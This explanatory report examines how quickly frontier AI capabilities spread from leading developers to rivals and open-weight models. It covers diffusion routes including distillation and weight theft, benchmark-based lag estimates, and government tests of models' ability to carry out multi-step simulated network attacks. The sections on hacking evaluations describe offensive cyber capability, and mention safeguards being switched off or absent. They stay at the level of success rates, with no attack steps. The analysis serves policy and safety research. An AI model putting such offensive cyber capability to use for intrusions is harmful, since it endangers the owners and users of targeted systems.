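# How quickly frontier AI capabilities spread after they are shown to work

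## What it means for a capability to spread after a demonstration

An AI capability spreads when something that only one developer's system could do becomes possible for other developers, governments and, often, anyone with a suitable computer. This usually starts with a demonstration, which publicly shows that the capability exists, whether or not the developer explains how they achieved it. Some other developers, now knowing it can be done, try to do it too. How long they need matters to companies that hope to earn back the cost of being first, and to governments considering nonproliferation policies, which try to limit how many actors obtain a dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons.

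Diffusion is the spread of a capability to more actors, whether through publication, purchase, theft or their own work. Replication is the narrower case in which another actor builds a system that does the same thing about as well, by any method. The replication lag is the time from a demonstration until a specified kind of follower has the capability. A figure for this lag means little unless whoever quotes it also states the start date and who the follower was.

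"About as well" leaves room for judgement, and for many purposes it is too strict. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), an economic model of the choice between releasing and withholding an AI system, instead uses the concept of an adequate substitute, a system good enough for a given actor's purpose. A model may be an adequate substitute for finding security flaws in software but no use for breaking into a network unaided. A criminal who needs only the flaws has caught up for his purposes well before any laboratory matches the leader's test scores.

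### What a demonstration gives away

A demonstration at least shows rivals that the attempt can succeed, and that alone probably speeds them up. A research project that may turn out to be impossible is hard to fund and easy to abandon at the first bad result. Once somebody else has succeeded, a bad result looks like a mistake to track down. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, touched on this in *Sam Altman in conversation with Patrick Collison* (2026), when his host asked why AI models had suddenly become good at programming. Several companies had crossed that threshold at about the same time, and Altman credited stronger reasoning, feedback from users and more data, adding that "once you know something's possible, it's much easier" to pursue it with vigour. He made that remark in passing, and it was only one of the four causes he gave. The similar timing could also have a simpler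 explanation, that the companies had all been working on the same problem for years and none needed the others' encouragement.

Physicists made the same argument, more forcefully, about the atomic bomb. Time reported in 1945 that the Atomic Scientists of Chicago, a group who had worked on the bomb, believed its greatest secret had been that it could be built at all, which Hiroshima revealed. They thought the Smyth report, a general account of the project published by the US War Department, then revealed how development had to proceed, so that a trained staff could follow it step by step. Their argument distinguishes knowing that a goal is reachable, which keeps a follower from giving up, from knowing the approach, which helps it avoid dead ends. The Americans had taken three years to get from the laboratory to the battlefield, and the group expected other countries to take two to five. This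 was a forecast, made when physicists were openly opposing official secrecy.

Cost is a third thing that can leak. In the same weeks, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr said publicly that the United States was producing 6.6 pounds of uranium 235 a day. A foreign engineer could begin to estimate the size of the plant from that figure. An AI developer gives similar hints when it publishes its prices or the size of its data centres. Followers can use these hints to judge whether they can afford to try, and some will conclude that they cannot.

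When a developer sells access to its system, anyone with an account can ask it questions and keep the answers, which has no parallel in the case of the bomb. A follower can measure its own work in progress against those answers and can also train on them.

### What stays behind

The *Time* article went on to say that once the method of manufacture was known, America's remaining advantage would be vast, costly facilities and engineering know-how, both of which have counterparts in AI.

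The facilities correspond to compute, the processing power that developers use to train, test and run AI models, and the chips that supply it. A model is a very large set of numbers called weights or parameters. Training means running enormous amounts of text and other data through the chips and adjusting the numbers a little at a time until the model performs well. A rival that has the full recipe but too few chips has to wait or settle for a weaker model.

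When training ends, however, the weights are a file. The developer of a closed model keeps that file private and lets customers use the model only through its service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them on their own hardware. Copying the file costs almost nothing, and the developer cannot recall the copies. So it is unusually easy in AI to have a capability without being able to produce it. Someone who downloads a model doesn't need the compute and skill that went into training it, although running a large model can still take expensive machines.

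Know-how is harder to define. The Hungarian-British chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, whose work in the 1950s and 1960s gave the subject its vocabulary, wrote that he could ride a bicycle but could not say how he kept his balance. He summarized this as "we can know more than we can tell". Tacit knowledge, in this tradition, is know-how that people gain by practice or personal contact and that written instructions leave out. A plausible example in AI is an engineer's ability to sense that a training run has begun to go wrong and judge which adjustment to try first.

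Tacit knowledge is skill that can't be written down, unlike a secret recipe, which a developer could write down but chooses not to, and which a spy could copy if someone did. It spreads when skilled people change jobs or when newcomers work beside them for long enough. If making frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given date) depends heavily on tacit knowledge, a leaked document will help a rival only a little, and hiring the engineer who wrote it may help much more. If it depends little on tacit knowledge, publication or espionage removes most of the obstacle, and the rival then mainly needs compute. A thief who takes a model's weights gets the results of the developer's skill without having to acquire it, but still has to learn how to make the next model.

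### The routes by which capabilities spread

The categories of open publication, replication, incremental research and independent discovery come from Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a study of how models like OpenAI's GPT-3 spread to other developers. The other categories are hiring, distillation and theft.

| Route | What happens | What the follower still has to supply |
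|---|---|---|
| Open publication | The developer releases the weights, the code or an account of the method | Hardware to run the weights; far more if there is only a paper |
| Deliberate replication | The follower sets out to match a particular system and trains its own | Compute, data and skilled staff |
| Incremental research | The follower changes an existing method slightly and arrives at something comparable or better | Compute, data and skilled staff |
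| Independent discovery | Two groups reach the same result without either copying the other | Everything, including the idea |
| Hiring | People who did the work take their know-how to a new employer | Compute and data |
| Distillation | The follower trains its own model on the outputs of the leader's | A model to start from, some compute and access to the outputs |
| Theft | An insider or intruder takes weights, code or documents | Hardware to run stolen weights; compute and skill to use stolen documents |

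In distillation, the follower sends the leading model many problems, stores the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The follower's model gains some of the original's abilities with a fraction of the effort needed to discover how to produce them. Developers of closed models try to stop this. OpenAI said it had technical measures against distillation and had worked with Microsoft to identify attempts and cut off the accounts behind them (Fortune, 2025).

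Followers also combine routes. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a post in the newsletter AI Proem, relays unverified, off-the-record accounts that its writer heard from people in the industry in Beijing. By these accounts, many Chinese laboratories start from a model whose weights the Chinese company DeepSeek has released, then concentrate on post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model how to behave and use tools. For this they want expert-labelled data. An American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a dataset, with one or two months of exclusive use. Afterwards, a Chinese laboratory buys part of the same dataset for $1–2 million, sometimes after first distilling the model that the American laboratory trained on it. "Months behind" would then reflect the time spent waiting for the data, buying it and training on it, rather than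 a gap in research talent. However, the post also cites technical reports in which the same Chinese laboratories describe a good deal of large-scale training of their own.

A follower with several routes to a capability gets it by whichever succeeds first. Commey's model gives each route its own constant chance of success per unit of time, and if the routes are independent, those chances add up. Suppose, for illustration, that theft alone would take a follower 24 months on average and its own research would take 12, so that the two together would take 8. A government that stopped theft completely would lengthen the average wait from 8 months to 12. The same measure would add far more delay if theft were the faster route. This arithmetic is only a guide, because real routes are not independent (one break-in can yield both weights and recipes), but it is a reason to ask what other routes a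 follower has before crediting a control with a delay.

### Who is following

A rival laboratory with similar resources already has chips, data and experienced staff. It may lack only confidence that an approach will work and a rough idea of what the approach is. A demonstration reveals these most readily, so such a laboratory should have the shortest lag.

A rival country is a more mixed follower because it contains several laboratories of differing strength and a government that can finance them and spy for them. Other governments may also be trying to keep advanced chips from those laboratories. In written testimony for a hearing of the US House select committee on China, Kyle Chan put China's top models behind the American frontier by "several months or more". His estimate compares the best models on each side, so it doesn't show how long a Chinese ministry or a second-rank Chinese company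 waits for the same capability.

Someone who downloads a model rather than building one has to wait until a developer somewhere releases weights that are good enough. The wait depends on commercial and political choices as well as technical difficulty, and it can end for everyone on the same day. Commey counts the delay before effective use separately, because users also need machines, staff and working routines before they can put the model to use.

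These differences can make a restriction counterproductive. A well-funded attacker may be able to steal a closed model, distil it or buy access through intermediaries, while a volunteer who maintains widely used software probably cannot do any of these. Withholding the model then delays the defender longer than the attacker. Commey derives this result for cases where attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, but whether that happens in practice has to be measured. Withholding may still be justified because it keeps the model from casual wrongdoers, who have no other route either.

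### Which clock to use

How quickly a capability appears to spread depends heavily on which dates are compared, as an invented example shows. Suppose that in month 0, researchers at a company first get a model to repair faults in large programs without help. The company announces the result in month 5 and opens a paid service in month 8. A rival's closed model matches the result in month 14, and an open-weight model first does so in month 20. By month 34, ordinary businesses use such models routinely.

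| Clock starts at | First match (month 14) | First open-weight match (month 20) | Wide use (month 34) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal result (month 0) | 14 months | 20 months | 34 months |
| Announcement (month 5) | 9 months | 15 months | 29 months |
| Public access (month 8) | 6 months | 12 months | 26 months |

The same set of events can yield nine correct lags, ranging from 6 to 34 months, depending on which start and end points are used. Studies of imitation normally do best to start at the announcement, since imitators had little to go on before it. The internal result is a better starting point for judging how long the company alone had the capability. For people who must protect themselves against misuse, the relevant period is from the first demonstration to wide availability, which some writers call the adaptation buffer.

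Outsiders seldom know the internal date. Altman recalled in the same interview that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 about eight months before releasing it, and that almost nobody outside the company knew. Measuring OpenAI's lead from the release date leaves out those eight months. The rival's model also has a hidden gap between completion and release, so the two errors may or may not cancel. The measured lag also doesn't show when the rival started work. If the rival in the invented case had started in month 2, it would have needed twelve months, and the nine-month lag from the announcement would make imitation look faster than it was.

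"Six months behind" has a further ambiguity, which Gan (2026) describes in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a model of an agreed pause between two rival countries. It can refer to the calendar lag, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now, or to the catch-up time, which is how long the leader could stop and still be ahead. The two differ if the follower relies partly on the leader's ideas. In the simplest version of the model, the follower's own research closes a fixed amount of the gap each month, while borrowing closes a fixed share of the remaining gap. As the follower nears a leader who has stopped, there is less left to borrow, so it covers the last stretch mostly through its own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind takes twelve months to draw level. Both numbers are assumptions taken from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.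 In the model, both can hold only if about four-fifths of the follower's initial progress comes from diffusion of the leader's ideas.

If a control only delays other actors, its value depends on what governments, defenders and developers can get done in the time gained. Policymakers therefore need to know how long a given control would delay each kind of follower, and whether anyone will use that time.

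## Measured gaps between the leading models and their followers

Published figures for how many months one group of models trails another are nearly always calendar lags calculated from scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems). The lag is the time between a follower model's release and the earliest date on which a leading model scored at least as high. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) applies this method to an index compiled by the company Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, scored 51 on that index, a level that OpenAI's closed GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier.

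The best closed model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 60. This 9-point gap compares two models on one date, and it can widen while the gap in months hardly changes.

### From scores to months

A single benchmark covers few skills and loses its use once the best models solve nearly all of it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The newsletter writer scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes the method, which comes from item response theory, a technique for comparing students through the exam questions they answer. Epoch gives each model a capability c, and each benchmark a difficulty d and a slope a, and predicts that

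score = σ(a(c − d)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve rising from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%, and the slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch then picks the values that best fit all the known scores, so a model can have a place on the scale without having taken every test. The units are arbitrary: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, sits at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

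These models successively held the highest score in Epoch's table of May 2026:

| Release date | Leading model | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.00 |
| 7 October 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 150.21 |
| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 153.45 |
| 11 December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 154.19 |
| 5 February 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 155.89 |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.63 |
| 5 March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 157.73 |
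| 23 April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.35 |

The Chinese company Moonshot released an open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on 20 April 2026, and it scored 151.60. The first model to beat that score, Gemini 3 Pro, had come out five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. It was also 6.1 points behind the leader at the time, GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but added only three days to the time lag.

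The top score rises in steps as new models are released, so a tiny difference in a follower's score can change its measured lag by months. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released on 7 April 2026, scored 149.94, just under GPT-5, which puts it eight months behind. With 0.3 points more, it would have passed both GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro, and its lag would have been 4.6 months, measured from Gemini 3 Pro. Epoch's uncertainty range for GLM-5.1 runs from 147.6 to 157.1, so its score is not known to within 0.3 points. The lag for any one model is therefore a rough figure, and an average over many models and dates is more reliable.

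### The gap on Epoch's index

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. Its May 2026 update, which covered only the first five months of that year, found a gap of four months, or 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

Epoch calculated the four-month average gap by taking the best open-weight model available on each day and finding the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It re-estimated the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open-weight model as having caught up if it scored higher than the leading model in at least 5% of them. This standard is lenient, and the average gap rose to six months when Epoch instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score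 outright.

The gap in points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch AI estimates that the leading score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes about seven months. Epoch compares the gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. The four-month figure is therefore closer to the shortest lag consistent with the data than to a central estimate.

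Since 2023, every model at the top of the index has been American. In a separate series for Chinese models, Epoch AI found that the best one trailed by an average of seven months up to the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. The 14-month gap dates from May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4, 14 months after its release. For this series, Epoch treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point of each other.

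The leading Chinese models averaged seven months behind and open-weight models averaged three, even though nearly all of those Chinese models have open weights. The gaps differ partly because Meta, an American company, made some of the strongest early open-weight models, while Chinese developers were further behind until about the middle of 2024. Different rules for counting two models as equal may explain some of the rest.

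People who want to run a model on their own computer wait longer, because the best open-weight models are too large. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs over a terabyte of memory even when compressed. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

The same list has newer figures for individual skills. In September 2026 Epoch found open-weight models about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The top score on that test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. In October Epoch put open-weight models six to seven months behind in hacking ability. Both lags are longer than the four-month lag on the general index.

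### Tests that developers have not seen

Developers can train their models towards public benchmarks, using similar problems or, in the worst case, the answers. A follower that does this more than the leader will seem closer than it is. The most direct evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, in April 2026. The model was about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, then two months old, on the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to report, but on CAISI's own tests it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old.

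CAISI also used item response theory, in a simpler form that estimates the difficulty of each task. It used 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and weighted five domains equally: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It had committed to its tests in advance, so it could not have chosen them to produce an unflattering result. DeepSeek V4 Pro came within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on all three mathematics tests. It scored 44% against GPT-5.5's 78% on PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language, and 46% against 79% on the puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, which only a few outsiders have seen. It also did much worse on a public hacking test that DeepSeek had left out of its report, so the measured gap depends on which tests are used as well as on whether they are secret.

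The same pattern holds across a wider set of 17 benchmarks, nine public and eight private. The gap here is the time from when a closed model first crosses a given score, usually a multiple of 5%, to when an open-weight model crosses it. OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several of these scores in September 2024 and DeepSeek's R1 crossed them in January 2025, a gap of 4.3 months. In spring 2026 the gap was roughly four to six months on the public benchmarks and eight to ten on the private ones, so the public benchmarks understated it by almost half. On both sets, the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since.

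The private figure may be somewhat too high. OpenAI has had access to problems from FrontierMath, one of the private tests, and closed models have received ARC-AGI questions through their developers' services. If either helped the closed models, they reached some scores earlier than their abilities warranted. On the other hand, the gap could be even larger on ordinary work. Developers train on the kinds of task that private benchmarks contain, even when they haven't seen the questions, and closed developers probably learn more about ordinary work from paying customers than open developers do.

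A small experiment by the blogger gleech tested whether Chinese models do worse than Western ones on new questions. It compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. Models had less chance to train on the 2025 questions, which human contestants found no harder. Chinese models lost an average of 21% of their 2024 score and Western models 10%, a difference with a p-value of 0.09. The difference was smaller in data from two other testing groups, at 19% against 16% in one and almost nothing in the other. The experiment is thin evidence on its own. gleech guessed that the true gap was about 12 months, partly because Chinese laboratories are short of chips.

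CAISI's next estimate of the lag was six months, down from eight. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, found the model similar in overall capability to GPT-5.2, from December 2025. The lower estimate doesn't establish that the gap shrank, because the July results leave out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had trailed furthest. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than DeepSeek V4 Pro two months earlier, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On standard coding benchmarks, Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, both released at most two months before it.

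### Agent tasks and the dispute over Kimi K3

Many developers now compete mainly on agent tasks, in which a model does a long job using tools such as a web browser or a command line. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an article from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) averaged four benchmarks of such tasks, covering software engineering, web research and office work. On this average, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. The second result matches CAISI's comparison of the same two models, although the two groups used largely different tests.

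Cloutier and colleagues also find that the gap is shrinking. They divide recent history into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and find that the time open-weight models took to match each era's first closed model halved from one era to the next. In the reasoning era, they count 8.5 months, from o1-preview in September 2024 to an updated R1 in May 2025. But the trend has only three points, and the middle one depends on which version of R1 is counted. On Epoch's index, the original R1, released in January 2025, had already beaten o1-preview by almost 4 points. Counting to that release, the reasoning gap closed in just over four months and the agent gap took slightly longer, so the time would not have halved between those two eras.

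The argument intensified when Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. According to flanders-china.be's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that the model had overturned the "conventional wisdom" of a six-to-eight-month lag. The Artificial Analysis index supports his claim. Kimi K3 ranked below only Claude Fable 5, which was 37 days old, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which was a week old, and above Claude Opus 4.8, which was 49 days old. On this basis, scaling01 puts the lag on the index at 1.2 to 1.6 months.

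Kimi K3's lag was 4.4 to 5.3 months on a preliminary ECI score that scaling01 computed from early results. Artificial Analysis's index gives a different lag because 58% of its weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. On FrontierMath, Kimi K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months old, and British and American government testers jointly rated it well below the leading models at hacking (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Fedasiuk's view is therefore defensible for everyday coding and office work but not for ability in general.

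These lags are all backward-looking, but scaling01 also estimated when Chinese models would reach the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. Extending the trend in Chinese scores gives March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90% range of about 9 to 14 months. This is more than twice the backward lag for Kimi K3, partly because Mythos Preview was far above the other models of its time and partly because Chinese scores were rising more slowly than American ones. The estimate also depends on an uncertain conversion, because Anthropic published a score for Mythos Preview only on its own version of the index.

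### Other biases and their direction

Poor hosting makes open-weight models look worse than they are. Testers who want to keep their questions private often avoid the Chinese developers' own services and pay another company to run the model. Faults in that company's set-up can lower the score without anyone noticing, which inflates the measured gap, especially on private benchmarks. This probably explains little of CAISI's eight-month gap, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on cloud machines it controlled and first checked that it could reproduce one of DeepSeek's published scores.

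Saturated tests, which the best models have nearly solved, hide the gap. In CAISI's July results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on one of the mathematics tests and GPT-5.5 scored 100%, so even a much stronger model could beat GLM-5.2 by only 1.4 points. An index that averages scores then counts mathematics as close to a tie. Item response theory reduces the problem because tests that every model passes have little effect on its estimate, but the estimate then depends on the few hard tests that remain. Cloutier and colleagues avoid saturation by choosing new benchmarks for each era, which makes the eras harder to compare.

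Comparing only released models understates the leaders' advantage. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the public got nothing comparable until Fable 5 in June. Measured from February, Kimi K3's lag on the Artificial Analysis index would be 4.7 months instead of 1.2. That correction is probably too large, since Moonshot's delay before announcing K3 would offset part of it. scaling01 suspects that more thorough safety testing by American laboratories conceals about another month of their lead.

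Such delays are not new. Cloutier and colleagues count 114 days from the assumed end of Mythos's training to the release of Fable 5, about half the delay before GPT-4's release. If those two cases are typical, comparisons of released models understated the lead more in 2023 than in 2026, and longer delays can't explain why open-weight models now seem to catch up faster.

Even an accurate score doesn't show how much computation a model needed to achieve it. scaling01 notes that Kimi K3 needs more computation than the American models to reason to an answer, and argues that a country with fewer chips could run fewer copies of an equally capable model, and run them more slowly. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their own set of agent tasks, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work.

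## How AI hacking ability passed from closed to open models

Averages over many skills can hide how fast a single dangerous one spreads. Hacking is the best-documented case, because the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested closed and open-weight models on the same simulated attacks. Whether a model is open also matters more for hacking than in most fields, because people who download a model can remove its safeguards and run it where nobody is watching for misuse.

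### The jump in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but restricted access because it judged the model too dangerous for general release. It also launched Project Glasswing, a programme worth more than $100 million to secure critical software. AISI tested the model on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the first tests, Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. No earlier model had completed it. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, while the next-best model, Claude Opus 4.6 from February, averaged 16. Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that by May a newer version had completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and had also beaten a second simulated network that no earlier model had beaten.

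OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. It also completed The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, though it failed on the second network. OpenAI can't have built such a model in 16 days, so it must have done most of the work before Mythos Preview became public, and can have learned very little from the demonstration that it still needed to know.

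GPT-5.5 did not match Mythos Preview at everything. According to jc-aiwiki's summary, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, a June 2026 review of the public evidence, put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development (writing software that takes advantage of a known flaw) and well ahead of GPT-5.5.

### AISI's estimate of July 2026

AISI published its first estimate of the open-weight lag in July. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro from April and GLM-5.2 from June, with older closed ones. The testers used 70 short tasks, most of them at the level of someone with one to ten years' experience in the field. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Opus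 4.5, five months older.

The lags were longer on The Last Ones, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from the six to ten it had measured internally for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

That range fits GLM-5.2 better than it fits DeepSeek V4 Pro, which did worse on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new, so DeepSeek V4 Pro was more than seven months behind the leading models on long attacks.

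Lyptus Research, a safety research firm, arrived at a similar figure using a different set of 291 tasks and help from ten security professionals. It measured each model by the length of task, in human working hours, that it could complete with a 50% success rate. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that open models trailed closed ones by about 5.7 months. Since 2024 that task length had also doubled every 5.7 months, so the best open models could manage tasks about half as long as the best closed ones could.

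GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had caught up with models that predated the April jump, so it was still unclear whether open models would reproduce that jump. AISI warned against treating the narrower gap as a forecast.

### Why short tasks and long attacks give different gaps

In a long attack, each step depends on the ones before it, so a slightly higher error rate per step makes the whole attack much less likely to succeed. A model that gets each of 32 equally hard steps right 99% of the time would complete the attack in 72% of attempts, while one that gets each step right 95% of the time would complete it in 19%. On a set of 70 short tasks, the same two models could score about the same.

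This makes long attacks better at exposing a shortfall, but it can't be the whole explanation. If GLM-5.2 had been as reliable as Opus 4.6 at every step, it would have finished as many attacks, and the lag in months would have been the same on both tests. Either the short tasks failed to detect a real difference, or long attacks also require something that GLM-5.2 had less of, such as the ability to follow a plan for hours. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, which looks more like an obstacle it couldn't pass than a gradual build-up of errors. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked hacking skill or persistence. It also treats the long attacks as weaker evidence because it has only a few simulated networks.

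### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and released its weights on 27 July, according to Forkast. In a joint test, UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3 reached step 17 of The Last Ones on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts. An open-weight model that could complete the attack was therefore available less than four months after Mythos Preview, though it was much less reliable than the best closed models, which by then succeeded in six or seven attempts out of ten.

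Kimi K3 was much further behind at exploit development. The agencies tested this with 41 flaws in a part of the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, while the top American models averaged 76.2%, according to *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026). Those models achieved the most serious outcome, which lets an attacker hijack the target, for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it for none.

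The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness at hacking. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a rival model trained on Claude's answers would learn its general skills but little of its hacking ability. Kimi K3's results fit this explanation, but a lack of training on hacking problems could also account for them.

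If blocked answers were the obstacle, it didn't last long. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, about two months after GLM-5.2. The company said that it used the same base model and that "every gain comes from post-training" (quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3*, 2026). GLM-5.3 scored 160 on the hacking version of Epoch's capabilities index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores of 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, and 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. The leading closed models had reached 171 by October. Some of these scores rest on only a few tests.

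*Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) derives the lag in its title from these figures, counting back from its publication in October. AISI instead counts from the announcement dates of the models it compares. By that method, Mythos Preview was only four months old when GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, came close to it. The longer figure includes the two months in which no open-weight model improved on GLM-5.3's score.

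### Kimi K3.1 Pro draws level with Claude Mythos 5

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5, which was modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking benchmarks. Moonshot put Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale on 23 October and promised to release its weights by 4 November. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro was the first open-weight model to perform comparably to Mythos 5.

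*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, on a small company network that followed basic security guidance, Kimi K3.1 Pro completed a 23-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10. On a harder version, where the attacker starts outside the network, Kimi K3.1 Pro succeeded once in 10 attempts and Mythos 5 never did, although their average progress was similar. Neither model completed an attack on the hardest network, which had no known weakness, in 12 attempts each.

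Ten attempts are too few to distinguish models this close, because a model that succeeds three times in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The results do rule out a gap as large as the one between Kimi K3 and the leaders in July.

In this table, which measures the lag from three starting points, 4 November is the deadline Moonshot set itself for publishing the weights.

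| Clock starts at | Kimi K3.1 Pro on sale (23 October) | Open weights (4 November) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff get Mythos Preview (24 February) | 7.9 months | 8.3 months |
| Announcement of Mythos Preview (7 April) | 6.5 months | 6.9 months |
| Release of Mythos 5 (9 June) | 4.5 months | 4.9 months |

The bottom row compares the two models that AISI tested against each other. AISI bases its view that the gap has "broadly held" since July on that row's 4.5 months. The middle row is more useful for defenders, who learned in April that models could do this and had just under seven months before anyone could download one at least roughly as capable. That assumes Kimi K3.1 Pro would also match Mythos Preview, which is likely, since Mythos 5 was the better of the two Mythos models.

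GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro each came from further training of an existing model. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the new model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training compute, spread across hundreds of kinds of work. A developer that already has a strong base model can apparently close much of a gap in hacking ability in two or three months.

### What the tests leave out

AISI's simulated networks have no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The designers planted an attack route in all but the hardest of the new ones. Completing them shows that a model can attack a small, poorly monitored network by itself, but breaking into a bank would be much harder. These simplifications apply to open and closed models alike, so they limit what can be concluded about real attacks more than they affect the estimated lag.

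Safeguards affect the comparison more. AISI switched off the safeguards on Mythos 5 to measure its full ability, but Anthropic's customers can't do that. Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Moonshot sells it, refused none of the tasks. A criminal with no special access might therefore find it more useful than Mythos 5, even though the two tied in the tests.

Open models are also cheaper to run. In the July study, one run at The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. One Opus run therefore cost as much as 71 runs with DeepSeek V4 Pro, though extra attempts help little if the model stalls at the same place each time, and a real target might notice them. Each successful run by Kimi K3.1 Pro cost about $42. If failed runs cost the same, a success rate of three in ten would mean spending about $140 per success.

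More spending also raises the scores. Lyptus Research gave GPT-5.3 Codex five times as much text to work with per task, and the length of the tasks it could complete rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. A well-funded attacker could get more out of an open or closed model than a fixed-budget test suggests.

### Whether Moonshot's cuts mattered

Moonshot said it had removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training because it planned to release the weights. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's own test of the effect, which used real software flaws. Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, a version of K3.1 Pro trained with that material solved 90.5%, and the released version solved 81%. The cuts therefore removed about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The released model still gained most of the hacking ability,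 probably as a by-product of better programming and more persistence on long tasks.

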